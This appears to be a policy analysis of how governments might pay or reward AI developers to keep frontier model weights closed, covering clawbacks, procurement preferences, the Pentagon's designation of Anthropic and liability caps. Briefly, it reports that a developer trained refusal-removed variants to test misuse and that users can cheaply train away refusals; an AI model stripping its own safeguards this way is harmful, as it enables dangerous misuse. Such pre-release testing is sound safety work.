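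The difficulty is deciding what counts as comparable. Thinking Machines had to make this judgment about its first Inkling models, which it published after finding them unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company tested what the Inkling models knew about biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats and how well they could apply that knowledge. Four outside organizations also probed the models before release. To see what users could do after removing the refusals, the company trained variants to comply with harmful requests. It found that these variants performed about as well on dangerous tasks as models anyone could already download.

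A general ranking would be a poor substitute for tests like these, because two models can look equal overall when only one has the ability that worries the government. Inkling 2 Small matches one version of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in Artificial Analysis' overall index, but Gemini scored 65 percent on research-level physics problems and Inkling scored 56 percent. Inkling beat a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one coding test, 25 percent to 11, but trailed it on another, 13 percent to 30.

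The clause should require the other model to be at least as capable as A's on the dangerous tasks. If "similar" were enough, A could publish something slightly stronger than the foreign model, B could cite A's release to publish something stronger again, and dangerous capability would spread in small steps. The comparison should also exclude models that A's partners built or that anyone distilled from A's own model. Otherwise A could trigger the clause itself. An independent tester should rule within weeks, because A loses money while it waits.

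### What happens if the firm publishes anyway

A clawback makes a firm return a benefit if it breaks its promise. The government can also sue for damages and refuse the firm future benefits. These remedies deter A only if they cost it at least as much as it would gain by publishing. Let G be that gain at a given moment, U the payments still to come, C the amount A would have to return, D the damages, F the value of future benefits A would lose, and q the chance that the government actually collects what A owes. A keeps its promise if

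U + q(C + D) + F ≥ G.

Suppose a rival has a setback in month 18, and A could now gain $500 million by publishing. A has received six installments, or $450 million, and expects another $150 million. If A would face no damages and lose no future benefits, its decision depends on the payment terms.

| Terms | What A expects to lose by publishing | Does A publish? |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining payments stop | $150 million | Yes |
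| Payments stop and A returns everything, with certainty | $600 million | No |
| Payments stop and A owes everything, with a 70 percent chance of collection | $465 million | Yes |
| An outside agent holds the full $600 million until month 24 | $600 million | No |

A clawback limited to the months A had not served would recover nothing in this example, because the government pays only after each quarter. Even a full clawback is hard to collect from a startup that has spent the money. Holding the money in escrow until the end avoids this problem, but A must then go two years without income from the deal and trust that the money will come.

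The government would struggle to prove damages after a release, because nobody could trace or price all the harm that others did with the model. The contract can set the damages in advance instead. American courts generally enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable forecast of the loss, but not if it is a punishment. The government could more easily refuse the firm future contracts, but that would do little to deter a firm that doesn't expect to want them.

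None of these remedies recovers the weights, because a court order against A would not bind anyone who already had a copy. The remedies protect the public only by deterring A from publishing. The government should therefore also require A to give notice, perhaps 60 days, before publishing any model that the promise might cover. If A gives notice and the government objects, a judge can still block publication.

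Weights can also get out without A's consent. If a thief breaks in, A is a victim too. Making A return everything after any theft would give it a strong reason to guard the weights, but an equally strong reason to hide a break-in. A should instead keep what it had earned if it maintained the agreed protections and reported the theft promptly. The government should be more suspicious of leaks by employees, because A chooses its staff and controls their access, and an executive who wanted to publish the weights could arrange a leak. A should have to show from its access records that it did not approve or tolerate the copying. After any theft or leak, the government should stop paying for that model, because A can no longer withhold it.

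### What unenforced pledges have achieved

A government could avoid this drafting and ask for a public pledge instead, as the White House did in 2023. Sixteen companies eventually signed eight voluntary commitments, including safety testing, information sharing and the protection of unreleased weights. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

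The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI first at 83 percent and Apple last at 13 percent. Companies scored worst on protecting weights, where the average is 17 percent in the study's summary and 23 percent in its results section, apparently because the text counts Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero while the table gives it full marks. The study found no public evidence of a program to detect insider threats at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, so an official worried about leaks could not assume that such programs existed.

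These scores measure disclosure, and a company may have good security that it doesn't describe in public. They also can't show whether the pledges changed anyone's behavior. The highest-scoring commitment, on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaged 92 percent partly because many companies made no such models and met it automatically. Firm C could likewise keep a non-release pledge by doing nothing. Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on the design of the commitments, which were vague, treated very different companies alike and had no mechanism for verification.

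The current administration has also relied on pledges. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here refers broadly to AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of protection that frontier developers should set up: internal controls on their models, a company team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. None of these limits the publication of weights, so Meta and Nvidia can keep releasing open models under the accord. Amazon and Reflection, which also release open models, did not sign it.

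President Trump called the accord "morally binding," and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalizing industry self-regulation. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. By December 31, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum standards in place and aim to have convened its board committee. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

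One weakness of the 2023 pledges was that outsiders couldn't easily see whether a company had acted. Deadlines make this easier. They matter less for a pledge not to publish weights, because anyone can see when a company posts a frontier model for download. But a company that has only pledged not to publish loses no payment by breaking its word. If A could gain $500 million by publishing, only the damage to its reputation would deter it.

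### Whether the government will keep its side

A also has to trust the government, particularly if its reward is held in escrow or is lighter regulation over many years. After A has given up its launch, a later Congress or president might withdraw the benefit.

The leading American case on this problem is *United States v. Winstar Corp.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1996. During the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators wanted healthy savings institutions and outside investors to take over failing ones. The failing institutions owed more than they owned, so to attract buyers, regulators agreed to let them treat the shortfall as an asset, called supervisory goodwill, and count it toward their legally required capital for many years. In 1989 Congress passed a law that sharply restricted the practice. Three institutions that had relied on the agreements no longer had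 enough capital. Regulators seized two of them, and the third, Glendale, survived by raising private money.

The government argued that it could not have promised to leave the law unchanged, but seven of the nine justices held it liable for breach of contract. The main opinion, which only some of the seven joined in full, drew a distinction that matters for any bargain with A. The regulators had not given up Congress's power to change the rules, but they had agreed that the government would bear the cost if a change prevented it from performing its side.

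Under a similar contract, A could not stop Congress from ending the benefit, but it could claim money if Congress did. The contract should state that the government bears this risk, because the justices disagreed about their reasons and a court might not infer such a term. The official who signs it must also have legal authority to make the promise, since an unauthorized promise generally doesn't bind the federal government.

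Even a firm that wins may wait years and get less than it expected. Glendale sued in 1990 and won about $909 million at trial in 1999, but an appeals court set that award aside. Its final award, in 2004, was about $381 million for costs it had borne because of the broken promise. A would have even more trouble proving its loss, since its $600 million is a forecast of profit from a launch that never happened. It should therefore ask for a contract that sets a fixed payment if the government withdraws. A should also check the contract for a termination-for-convenience clause, a standard term in federal purchasing contracts that lets the government end a deal early and usually pay only for work already done and the costs of stopping. That clause could remove most of the protection that *Winstar* seems to offer.

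An executive order gives A much weaker protection. A president can revoke a predecessor's order, and such orders usually include a statement that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court. President Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months before President Trump rescinded it. If A saw a one-in-four chance of losing a $600 million benefit this way without compensation, it would value the benefit at only $450 million and refuse the deal. The government would have to offer $800 million in benefits by executive order to match a reliable contract for $600 million.

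## Procurement preferences

A government can most readily reward a firm by buying its products. Federal agencies already buy AI models, and a procurement preference would give firms that promise not to release their frontier model weights a better chance of winning those sales. The government would make no separate payment for the promise, but it would get higher prices or a weaker product whenever the preference changed which firm it chose.

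### Four kinds of preference

An agency that wants to buy something usually publishes a solicitation describing what it needs and how it will judge offers. The solicitation could favor closed developers at several points.

| Form | What the promise gets the firm | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility condition | The right to bid at all | The agency needs the condition, or a law authorizes it |
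| Extra points | A higher score for its offer | The solicitation announces the factor |
| Reserved contract | A contest with few rivals or none | A statute, or a recognized exception to open competition |
| Faster security authorization | An earlier start on sales | The product still passes the security review |

An agency may restrict who can compete for a contract only as far as its needs require or the law authorizes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Key Legal Requirements for Executive Agencies in Entering Procurement Contracts* (2015). If a rival objects, the agency must show that the restriction is reasonably necessary, under Government Accountability Office (GAO) decisions excerpted in Wifcon's *FAR 11.002 (a) (1)*. Agencies have more latitude when they buy for national defense or human safety.

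An agency that wants a model to screen its email could probably pass this test for that one model, because attackers who had the weights could test messages on a private copy until one got through. The agency would have far more trouble justifying a promise that covers every frontier model the firm builds. The public may have an interest in keeping those other models closed, but the agency does not need them closed to screen its email.

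A condition that broad would need a new statute or a generous reading of the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets presidents set the contracting policies they consider necessary for "economy" or "efficiency." The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* (2012) describes legal challenges to orders that relied on the act. Several courts later blocked President Biden's 2021 vaccine mandate for contractors because they doubted that the act authorized it. A promise to withhold weights also doesn't obviously make anything the government buys cheaper or better.

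Giving closed-weight models extra points in scoring is easier to defend than excluding open-weight models, since open-weight developers can still bid and win with a better product. Agencies must score offers only on the factors named in the solicitation, so they would have to disclose this preference there.

Reserved contracts mostly rest on statutes that help particular sellers, such as small businesses. The Department of Energy (2025) lists seven exceptions to open competition in the rewritten federal purchasing rules, including national security and the public interest. The national security exception applies only when revealing what the agency needs would itself compromise security. The public interest exception is a better fit for reserved contracts, but the head of the agency has to invoke it and notify Congress 30 days before the award. According to Ward & Berry's *The Revolutionary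 FAR Overhaul (RFO) Continues to Progress*, rules proposed since then simplify the text without changing competition policy in substance. Congress may take an interest in creative uses of the exceptions, since Fiorentino and Carpenter (2026) suggest in *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* that it consider how much discretion agencies should have over them.

Congress lets the Pentagon sign "other transactions" for research and prototypes, which are exempt from most of the ordinary purchasing rules. The Pentagon used them for its first large agreements with frontier developers in 2025. A promise not to release model weights would probably be easier to include in one of those agreements than in a standard contract.

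The government could offer faster security authorization to firms that promise to keep their frontier model weights closed, without excluding other firms from bidding. An agency official has to approve any AI system that runs on the agency's behalf before the agency can use it, and the wait can cost a seller months of revenue. FedRAMP, the government's cloud security program, did something similar in August 2025, when it began giving priority to certain AI chat services. Faster authorization would mean little to a firm that already has its approvals, or to one whose models agencies can download and run inside systems they have already approved.

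Nvidia or Reflection, which publish their models, could file a bid protest against any of these preferences with the agency, the GAO or the Court of Federal Claims. They would have to prove that the agency had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, but a timely GAO protest often halts the award automatically, so even an unsuccessful one can delay the purchase.

### What the White House tells agencies to look for

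Current White House guidance leans toward openness. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, White House budget director Vought (2025) tells agencies to avoid costly dependence on a single vendor, and to ask for clear licensing and pricing and for terms that let them move data and models elsewhere. A footnote includes open-source licenses for AI models among the practices that agencies might reward when they score offers, but Vought offers no credit for keeping weights closed.

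The list gives only examples, so an agency could add a non-release factor without plainly breaking the guidance. It would then have to explain how favoring closed models fits with the instructions on dependence. The guidance doesn't cover intelligence agencies or AI in national security systems. Buyers in these areas have the most discretion and the strongest reasons to want weights kept secret.

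Agencies already buy AI under one politically motivated condition. A July 2025 executive order requires them to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles." The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that other agencies use, took its contract language for the order through two rounds of public comment and ended up removing most references to the principles. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who thought the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually." The final clause asks contractors to make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. The Pentagon issued guidance on the same directives in October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

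A non-release condition would be easier to apply than a condition about ideology. Anyone can check whether a firm has posted a model's weights, but people will keep disagreeing about what counts as ideological.

GSA also came close to accidentally creating a preference for closed models. Its June 2026 draft would have made contractors pass many of its requirements down to the model's developer. Nvidia objected that this would shut open models out of federal contracts, because a developer who posts weights publicly may have no relationship with the government and cannot accept its terms. Microsoft and Palantir shared the concern about open models, and Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. A deliberate preference would probably face at least as much opposition.

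The final clause took effect on October 19. It binds only subcontractors that handle government data, and only when the government itself is buying the AI (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors need not pass down its foreign-control rules for models whose code and training data are published along with their weights, but open-weight models get no such exemption. The clause defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are public but whose training code and data are not, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A non-release promise could borrow the part about public parameters, but it should forbid publishing the weights with or without the code and data.

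### How much federal business is worth

Federal spending on AI is hard to total because agencies buy much of it inside larger contracts for cloud services, software and consulting. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, put the potential value of federal AI contracts at about $4.6 billion as of August 2023, nearly all of it at the Defense Department. That figure is old, and it includes options the government may never use and contracts with many companies that don't build models.

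The largest known federal agreements with frontier developers are much smaller. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and OpenAI, Google and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling that summer. Spread over two years, $200 million is $100 million a year. That would have been about 0.7 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which the company put at $14 billion in February 2026, and about 0.4 percent of OpenAI's, which the company put at $2 billion a month in March. Both companies were growing fast, so the percentages have probably fallen since.

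The leading developers seem to value federal customers beyond what those customers pay. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year of their products for $1. Government employees who learn a product may ask for it later at full price, and contractors may buy what their client uses. But both firms keep their best models closed anyway, so a preference for closed models would reward them for an existing practice.

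The firms that release model weights to help sell another product are mostly too large for a federal contract to change their release policy. Nvidia will not alter its chip strategy for $100 million a year. A contract could determine whether a young company with a strong model, few paying customers and no settled release policy publishes its weights. Reflection is young and already sells to agencies, but it advertises openness as its main attraction, so a federal contract would have to make up for the customers it lost by closing its models.

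The invented firms from the earlier example make this concrete. Suppose the government expects to award $1 billion in AI contracts over the two years of the promise. Firm A has a 20 percent chance of winning them, the promise would raise that chance to 40 percent, and A keeps 30 percent of its contract revenue as profit. The preference is worth

B = $1 billion × (0.40 − 0.20) × 0.30 = $60 million.

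Firm A gives up $600 million by keeping its weights closed, and the preference covers a tenth of that. It covers a fifth of the $300 million that firm B gives up. With the same improvement in each firm's chances, the government would need $5 billion of contracts to persuade B and $10 billion to persuade A. Reserving the whole $1 billion for A would raise its chance from 20 percent to certainty, but would still be worth only $240 million. Firm C, which planned to stay closed anyway, would accept any of these offers.

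Even $60 million may be too high, because it assumes that only A makes the promise. Developers that already keep their models closed would presumably make it at once. Suppose A is one of five equally good bidders, each with a 20 percent chance of winning. If the promise lifts one bidder to 40 percent, the other four fall to 15 percent each, so a firm that promises is about 2.7 times as likely to win as a rival that doesn't. If that ratio holds and the other four all promise, A has about a 9 percent chance without the promise and a 20 percent chance with it. Promising then gains A about 11 percentage points, worth $34 million.

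A also has to make a decision that is hard to reverse for only a chance of winning the contract. If it withholds its weights for two years and loses the competition, it has given up $600 million with nothing in return. The government can avoid this by making the promise binding only if A wins, but then the losers remain free to publish their weights. Choosing several winners would bind more developers, though each would expect a smaller share of the orders.

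The government's cost depends on how much the preference weakens competition. If the preference raises the price of the $1 billion in contracts by 6 percent, the government spends $60 million more. Above 6 percent, it would do better to run an ordinary competition and pay A in cash.

### Closed models that look approved

Buyers may come to favor closed models even without a procurement rule. The White House's decision in August 2026 to leave open-weight models out of its voluntary review of frontier models could have that effect. Nolan reports concern among smaller and open-source labs that the arrangement would entrench closed models that customers regarded as "government-approved" (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Fortune, 2026). Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

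Nolan reports developers' fears but gives no figures on lost sales. She also reports the opposite argument, that open developers might catch up faster because they faced fewer regulatory obstacles. Both effects could occur together, since a firm might release its model sooner and still lose cautious customers, such as banks and agencies, that want an official to review it first.

If the fear proves justified, the review raises K, the gain from staying closed, for any firm whose customers care about it. But the firm promises the government nothing in exchange, so it could still publish its weights later.

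### What agencies want from open weights

Agencies have practical reasons to prefer a model they can download. They can run and examine it on their own machines, keep one version for years, and hire a different company to operate it. A preference for closed models would make agencies more dependent on a single supplier and remove some of the competing products that keep prices down. An agency might not discover the added cost until it had to renew the contract.

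A closed model can meet several of these needs, because the developer can install the weights on an agency's own servers if the agency promises not to release them. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The license would determine how thoroughly agency staff could test a model installed this way and whether they could keep a chosen version.

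Replacing the supplier is harder because, when the license ends, the agency may lose the model and whatever it has built on it, and no other company can lawfully take over the maintenance. In his guidance, Vought tells agencies to make sure that components stay available for as long as they may need them. For a closed model, that could mean a right to keep running the installed version after the contract expires, at a price fixed in advance.

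Agencies can also spread their purchases among several closed suppliers. Jamison (2026) reports in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* that the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring and benefits, keeps access to four AI tools. Having several tools protects the agency if one vendor raises its prices, as long as staff can move their work between them. It helps less when an agency has spent years adapting a specialized system to one model.

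Installing models on government servers therefore answers most of the objection about control but only part of the one about dependence. It also puts copies of the weights in more places where they could be stolen.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A large customer can also punish a supplier. Anthropic kept Claude closed and sold it to the Pentagon, but the two later disagreed over military use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and defense contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

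The department relied on two legal designations, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk covered by the law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*; Press Rundown). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

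Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the secretary had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20.

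The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about permitted uses of Claude, and nobody asked Anthropic to publish the model's weights. But keeping the weights closed helped give the company a say in those uses. If the Pentagon could have downloaded the weights, it could have run the model without Anthropic's help, whatever the license said. A firm could promise one department that it will keep its weights closed, and another department could later punish it for the limits that closed weights let it set.

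The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

Firm A should deduct that risk from the value of the preference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one supplier in ten ends up in such a dispute, and that a designation would cost A $500 million in profit because defense contractors would have to stop using its models in their Pentagon work. The preference makes A 20 percentage points more likely to become a supplier, so it adds $10 million to A's expected losses, which reduces the preference's value from $60 million to $50 million. The government could restore some of that value at little expense by agreeing before A signs which uses A may refuse, and by promising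 notice and a hearing before any exclusion.

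## Liability and antitrust safe harbors

In the invented example, a procurement preference gives firm A only about a tenth of what it loses by keeping its weights closed. Protection from lawsuits might be worth more to a developer, because one catastrophe could cost it more than it owns. Under a liability safe harbor, a firm that kept its weights closed as promised would owe victims less, or nothing, if its model contributed to a disaster. An antitrust safe harbor would let it cooperate with competitors on security without risking an antitrust suit for doing so. Both appeal to legislators because neither needs a budget, though both still impose costs on somebody.

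### What a victim could sue for

Suppose a criminal uses A's model to attack a hospital's network, and patients die. The families may never find the criminal, who probably couldn't pay them, so they sue A. Their claims would arise mainly under state law. To prove negligence, they would have to show that A failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the deaths. A product liability claim would require showing that the model had a defective design or lacked an adequate warning.

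Both claims are hard to apply to software. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product, and a firm that gives files away may not count as a seller. Many cyberattacks cause only financial loss, which negligence law often doesn't cover. A might disclaim all responsibility in its license, but the families never agreed to that license.

If A had published the weights, the families would have a stronger argument that A should have foreseen the attack. A defendant can often escape liability by blaming a criminal's deliberate act, but usually not if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Publishers can hardly claim that misuse was unforeseeable, since the open letter that Nvidia hosts acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks." Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) notes that users can cheaply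 train away a model's refusals. A closed developer can foresee misuse too, but it can point to its filters and account checks as evidence of reasonable care.

A developer that publishes its model's weights is less exposed to liability for harm if someone else has altered the model. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker was hurt after a customer cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine. New York's highest court held that the maker was not liable for a defective design once a customer had substantially altered the machine. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenage employee lost a hand in a meat grinder after a store removed its guard. The same court held that a maker might still have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard. By analogy, if a stranger trains away a model's refusals, the developer has a fair defense against a design-defect claim and a weaker one against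 a failure-to-warn claim, though a warning would not stop a criminal. Other states have different rules.

A developer's control over the use of its model affects what victims can blame it for and how long it is exposed to new claims. A closed developer that learns a customer is using its model in an attack can close the account that day, so victims' families can blame it for any delay. A developer that has published its weights cannot cut off access, so the families would have to challenge its decision to publish. Other victims could challenge the same decision for as long as anyone kept a copy. An August 2026 commentary in the Washington Examiner opposed making developers "indefinitely liable for what unknown third parties later build."

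A closed developer keeps logs that can link requests to accounts. An attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with the developer, and victims' families may never learn which model the attacker used. Publishing model weights can therefore make a developer look more careless but also harder to sue, so neither choice clearly carries the lower legal risk.

American courts appear not to have decided, as of late 2026, whether a developer that publishes weights is liable when a stranger misuses them. The nearest rulings concern closed services. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, and a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed in May 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that victims of terrorism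 could not sue social media companies for aiding the Islamic State merely because its members had used services open to everyone. That case turned on a federal antiterrorism law and does not settle what state negligence law requires. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Florida to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. That case concerns OpenAI's future conduct, so a win for Florida would not establish what a developer that publishes weights owes to victims of misuse.

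### How nuclear operators got their cap

Congress has capped an industry's liability before. In the 1950s, private companies hesitated to build nuclear reactors because one accident could bankrupt them and insurers would not sell enough coverage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 offered them a bargain, which works as follows for a large commercial reactor today:

1. The operator obtains a federal license and submits to continuing inspection.
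2. It buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
3. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in annual installments. With roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and the pool together come to about $16 billion.
4. Liability for the accident ends at that total, for the operator and its suppliers alike.
5. If regulators declare the accident extraordinary, the operator gives up most of its defenses, and victims do not have to prove that it was careless.

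Above the cap, the act commits Congress to consider what further compensation victims need, but not to pay any particular amount, so victims bear the remaining loss unless Congress votes them money. The original version put more of the risk on taxpayers. Operators carried $60 million of private insurance, and the government promised up to $500 million more.

The Supreme Court upheld the Price-Anderson Act's cap on nuclear liability in 1978, partly because the act gave victims surer compensation in return. No accident has yet required payment from the layers of coverage above the primary insurance. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the largest at an American commercial reactor, insurers paid about $71 million, and regulators did not declare the accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". In 2024 Congress extended the act for 40 years.

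### How sellers of antiterrorism products got theirs

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, makers of security products feared that victims of another attack would sue them if a scanner missed a bomb. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets a seller apply to the Department of Homeland Security for liability protection by submitting evidence that its product works. The department also considers the size of the seller's legal risk and, as a statutory test of additionality, whether the seller would probably keep the product off the market without protection.

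The lower level of protection, called designation, requires the seller to carry as much insurance as the department specifies. It caps the seller's liability at that amount and bars punitive damages. The higher level, certification, adds a presumption that usually defeats the whole claim unless the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct in its application. Both apply only after an act of terrorism. The statute has no industry pool like the nuclear one, so victims bear any losses the seller's insurance doesn't cover.

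The limits of such a shield can remain unclear for years. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas festival in 2017, the hotel company MGM sued more than a thousand victims, asking courts to rule that the SAFETY Act barred their claims because the festival's security contractor held a certification. MGM then agreed to settle for up to $800 million, and no court decided the question.

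### Bills on AI liability

Several legislators have proposed similar protection for AI developers, but none of the proposals below makes closed weights a condition.

| Proposal | What the developer must do | What it gets | If it publishes weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (Congress, 2025) | Publish and update documents describing the model | Immunity when professionals use the model in their work | It can still qualify |
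| SB 813, early versions (California, 2025) | Win certification from a private body | Immunity or, in a later version, a presumption of reasonable care | No stated effect |
| SB 813 as enacted (2026) | Nothing, because audits are voluntary | No shield | No effect |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | Publish a safety protocol, follow it, and report test results | No liability for disasters it did not cause intentionally or recklessly | It can still qualify |

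Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, a developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety and would have to justify each redaction in writing. Particle's *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits* says the developer would have 30 days to update its documents after deploying a new version or finding a significant failure, and would get no immunity for recklessness or fraud. Cryptonewz (2025) reported that the bill would not force developers to open their models. The bill deals with cases like a doctor's wrong diagnosis, so it would do little about the criminal misuse that makes open frontier weights worrying. As of April 2026, AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* listed no cosponsors and no action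 since the bill's introduction.

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by models that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The state attorney general would have chosen the certifying bodies. A later version weakened the immunity to a presumption of reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with evidence, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* show. The certifying body could also have withdrawn approval from a model that no longer met its requirements. That power would have worked better for closed models, because a developer can't recall weights it has already published.

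The legislature removed the presumption in January 2026, before either house had passed the bill. By July, AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The governor signed it in September. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The bill passed only after losing the presumption, but one bill is weak evidence about the politics of liability shields.

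Illinois General Assembly bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect developers from claims over critical harms, which it defines as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. Because the protection covers only harms above these thresholds, a developer could remain liable for a smaller attack while being protected from claims over a larger one.

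The Illinois bill may even slightly favor publishing weights. A developer would have to describe how it monitors for critical harm only to the extent that it deploys the model itself, so one that only posted the weights would have less to describe. The bill would also let a developer meet some of the requirements by signing an agreement that allows a federal agency to test its models, and legislators could require that agreement to include a promise not to release the weights.

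OpenAI supported the bill, but Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card," according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Law professor Anat Lior told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities doesn't usually depend on a company's state of mind, and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. Experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

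The White House said in a March 2026 framework that states should not penalize developers when third parties use their models unlawfully, according to the law firm Steptoe. Most later proposals would preserve or expand liability. A bipartisan House draft in June would have kept product liability and other common-law claims, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI firms (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). At the end of that month, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for misuse of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). In October, Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).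 EconoTimes reported in November that Democrats, who will control both chambers from January, were preparing further bills (*Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*). If any of these pass, developers will face more liability and benefit more from a shield against it.

### What a cap would be worth to firm A

Suppose, with invented figures, that A sees a 0.5 percent chance over the two years that its closed model will lead to a $20 billion judgment. Congress offers to cap A's liability at $5 billion if it keeps its weights closed. The cap would save A $15 billion if the judgment came, so it is worth

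B = 0.005 × ($20 billion − $5 billion) = $75 million.

The liability cap would be worth $75 million to firm A, an eighth of the $600 million it gives up by staying closed. If firm B faced the same risk, the cap would cover a quarter of its $300 million. Firm C would accept the cap without changing its behavior. The estimate for A depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Situation | Calculation | Value to A |
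|---|---|---|
| $5 billion cap | 0.5% × $15 billion | $75 million |
| Complete immunity | 0.5% × $20 billion | $100 million |
| $5 billion cap, but A could never pay more than $8 billion | 0.5% × $3 billion | $15 million |
| $5 billion cap, with a 4 percent chance of the judgment | 4% × $15 billion | $600 million |

Even complete immunity would be worth far less than A's price. The third row applies to a startup, because bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect from it. The last row is more troubling. A liability cap alone would persuade A only if A thought a catastrophic judgment was quite likely, so the cap rewards developers most when their models are most dangerous.

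A might pay somewhat more than $75 million for the cap, because its investors may want to avoid even a small chance of ruin and insurers may refuse to cover an unlimited risk. But the cap would do little to deter A from breaking its promise late in the term. If A published the weights in month 18, it would lose only the last six months of protection, worth about $19 million, and might bring in $500 million. The government would at least have no money to recover, since it never paid A any.

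Victims bear the cost of the cap, not the Treasury. If the judgment comes, they lose $15 billion in compensation, so their expected loss is the same $75 million that A gains. If all three firms accepted and faced the same risk, victims' expected loss would be $225 million. The government could instead let victims collect the full $20 billion and reimburse A for everything above $5 billion. A would gain just as much, but taxpayers would carry the risk, and Congress would have to account for the cost before agreeing to it.

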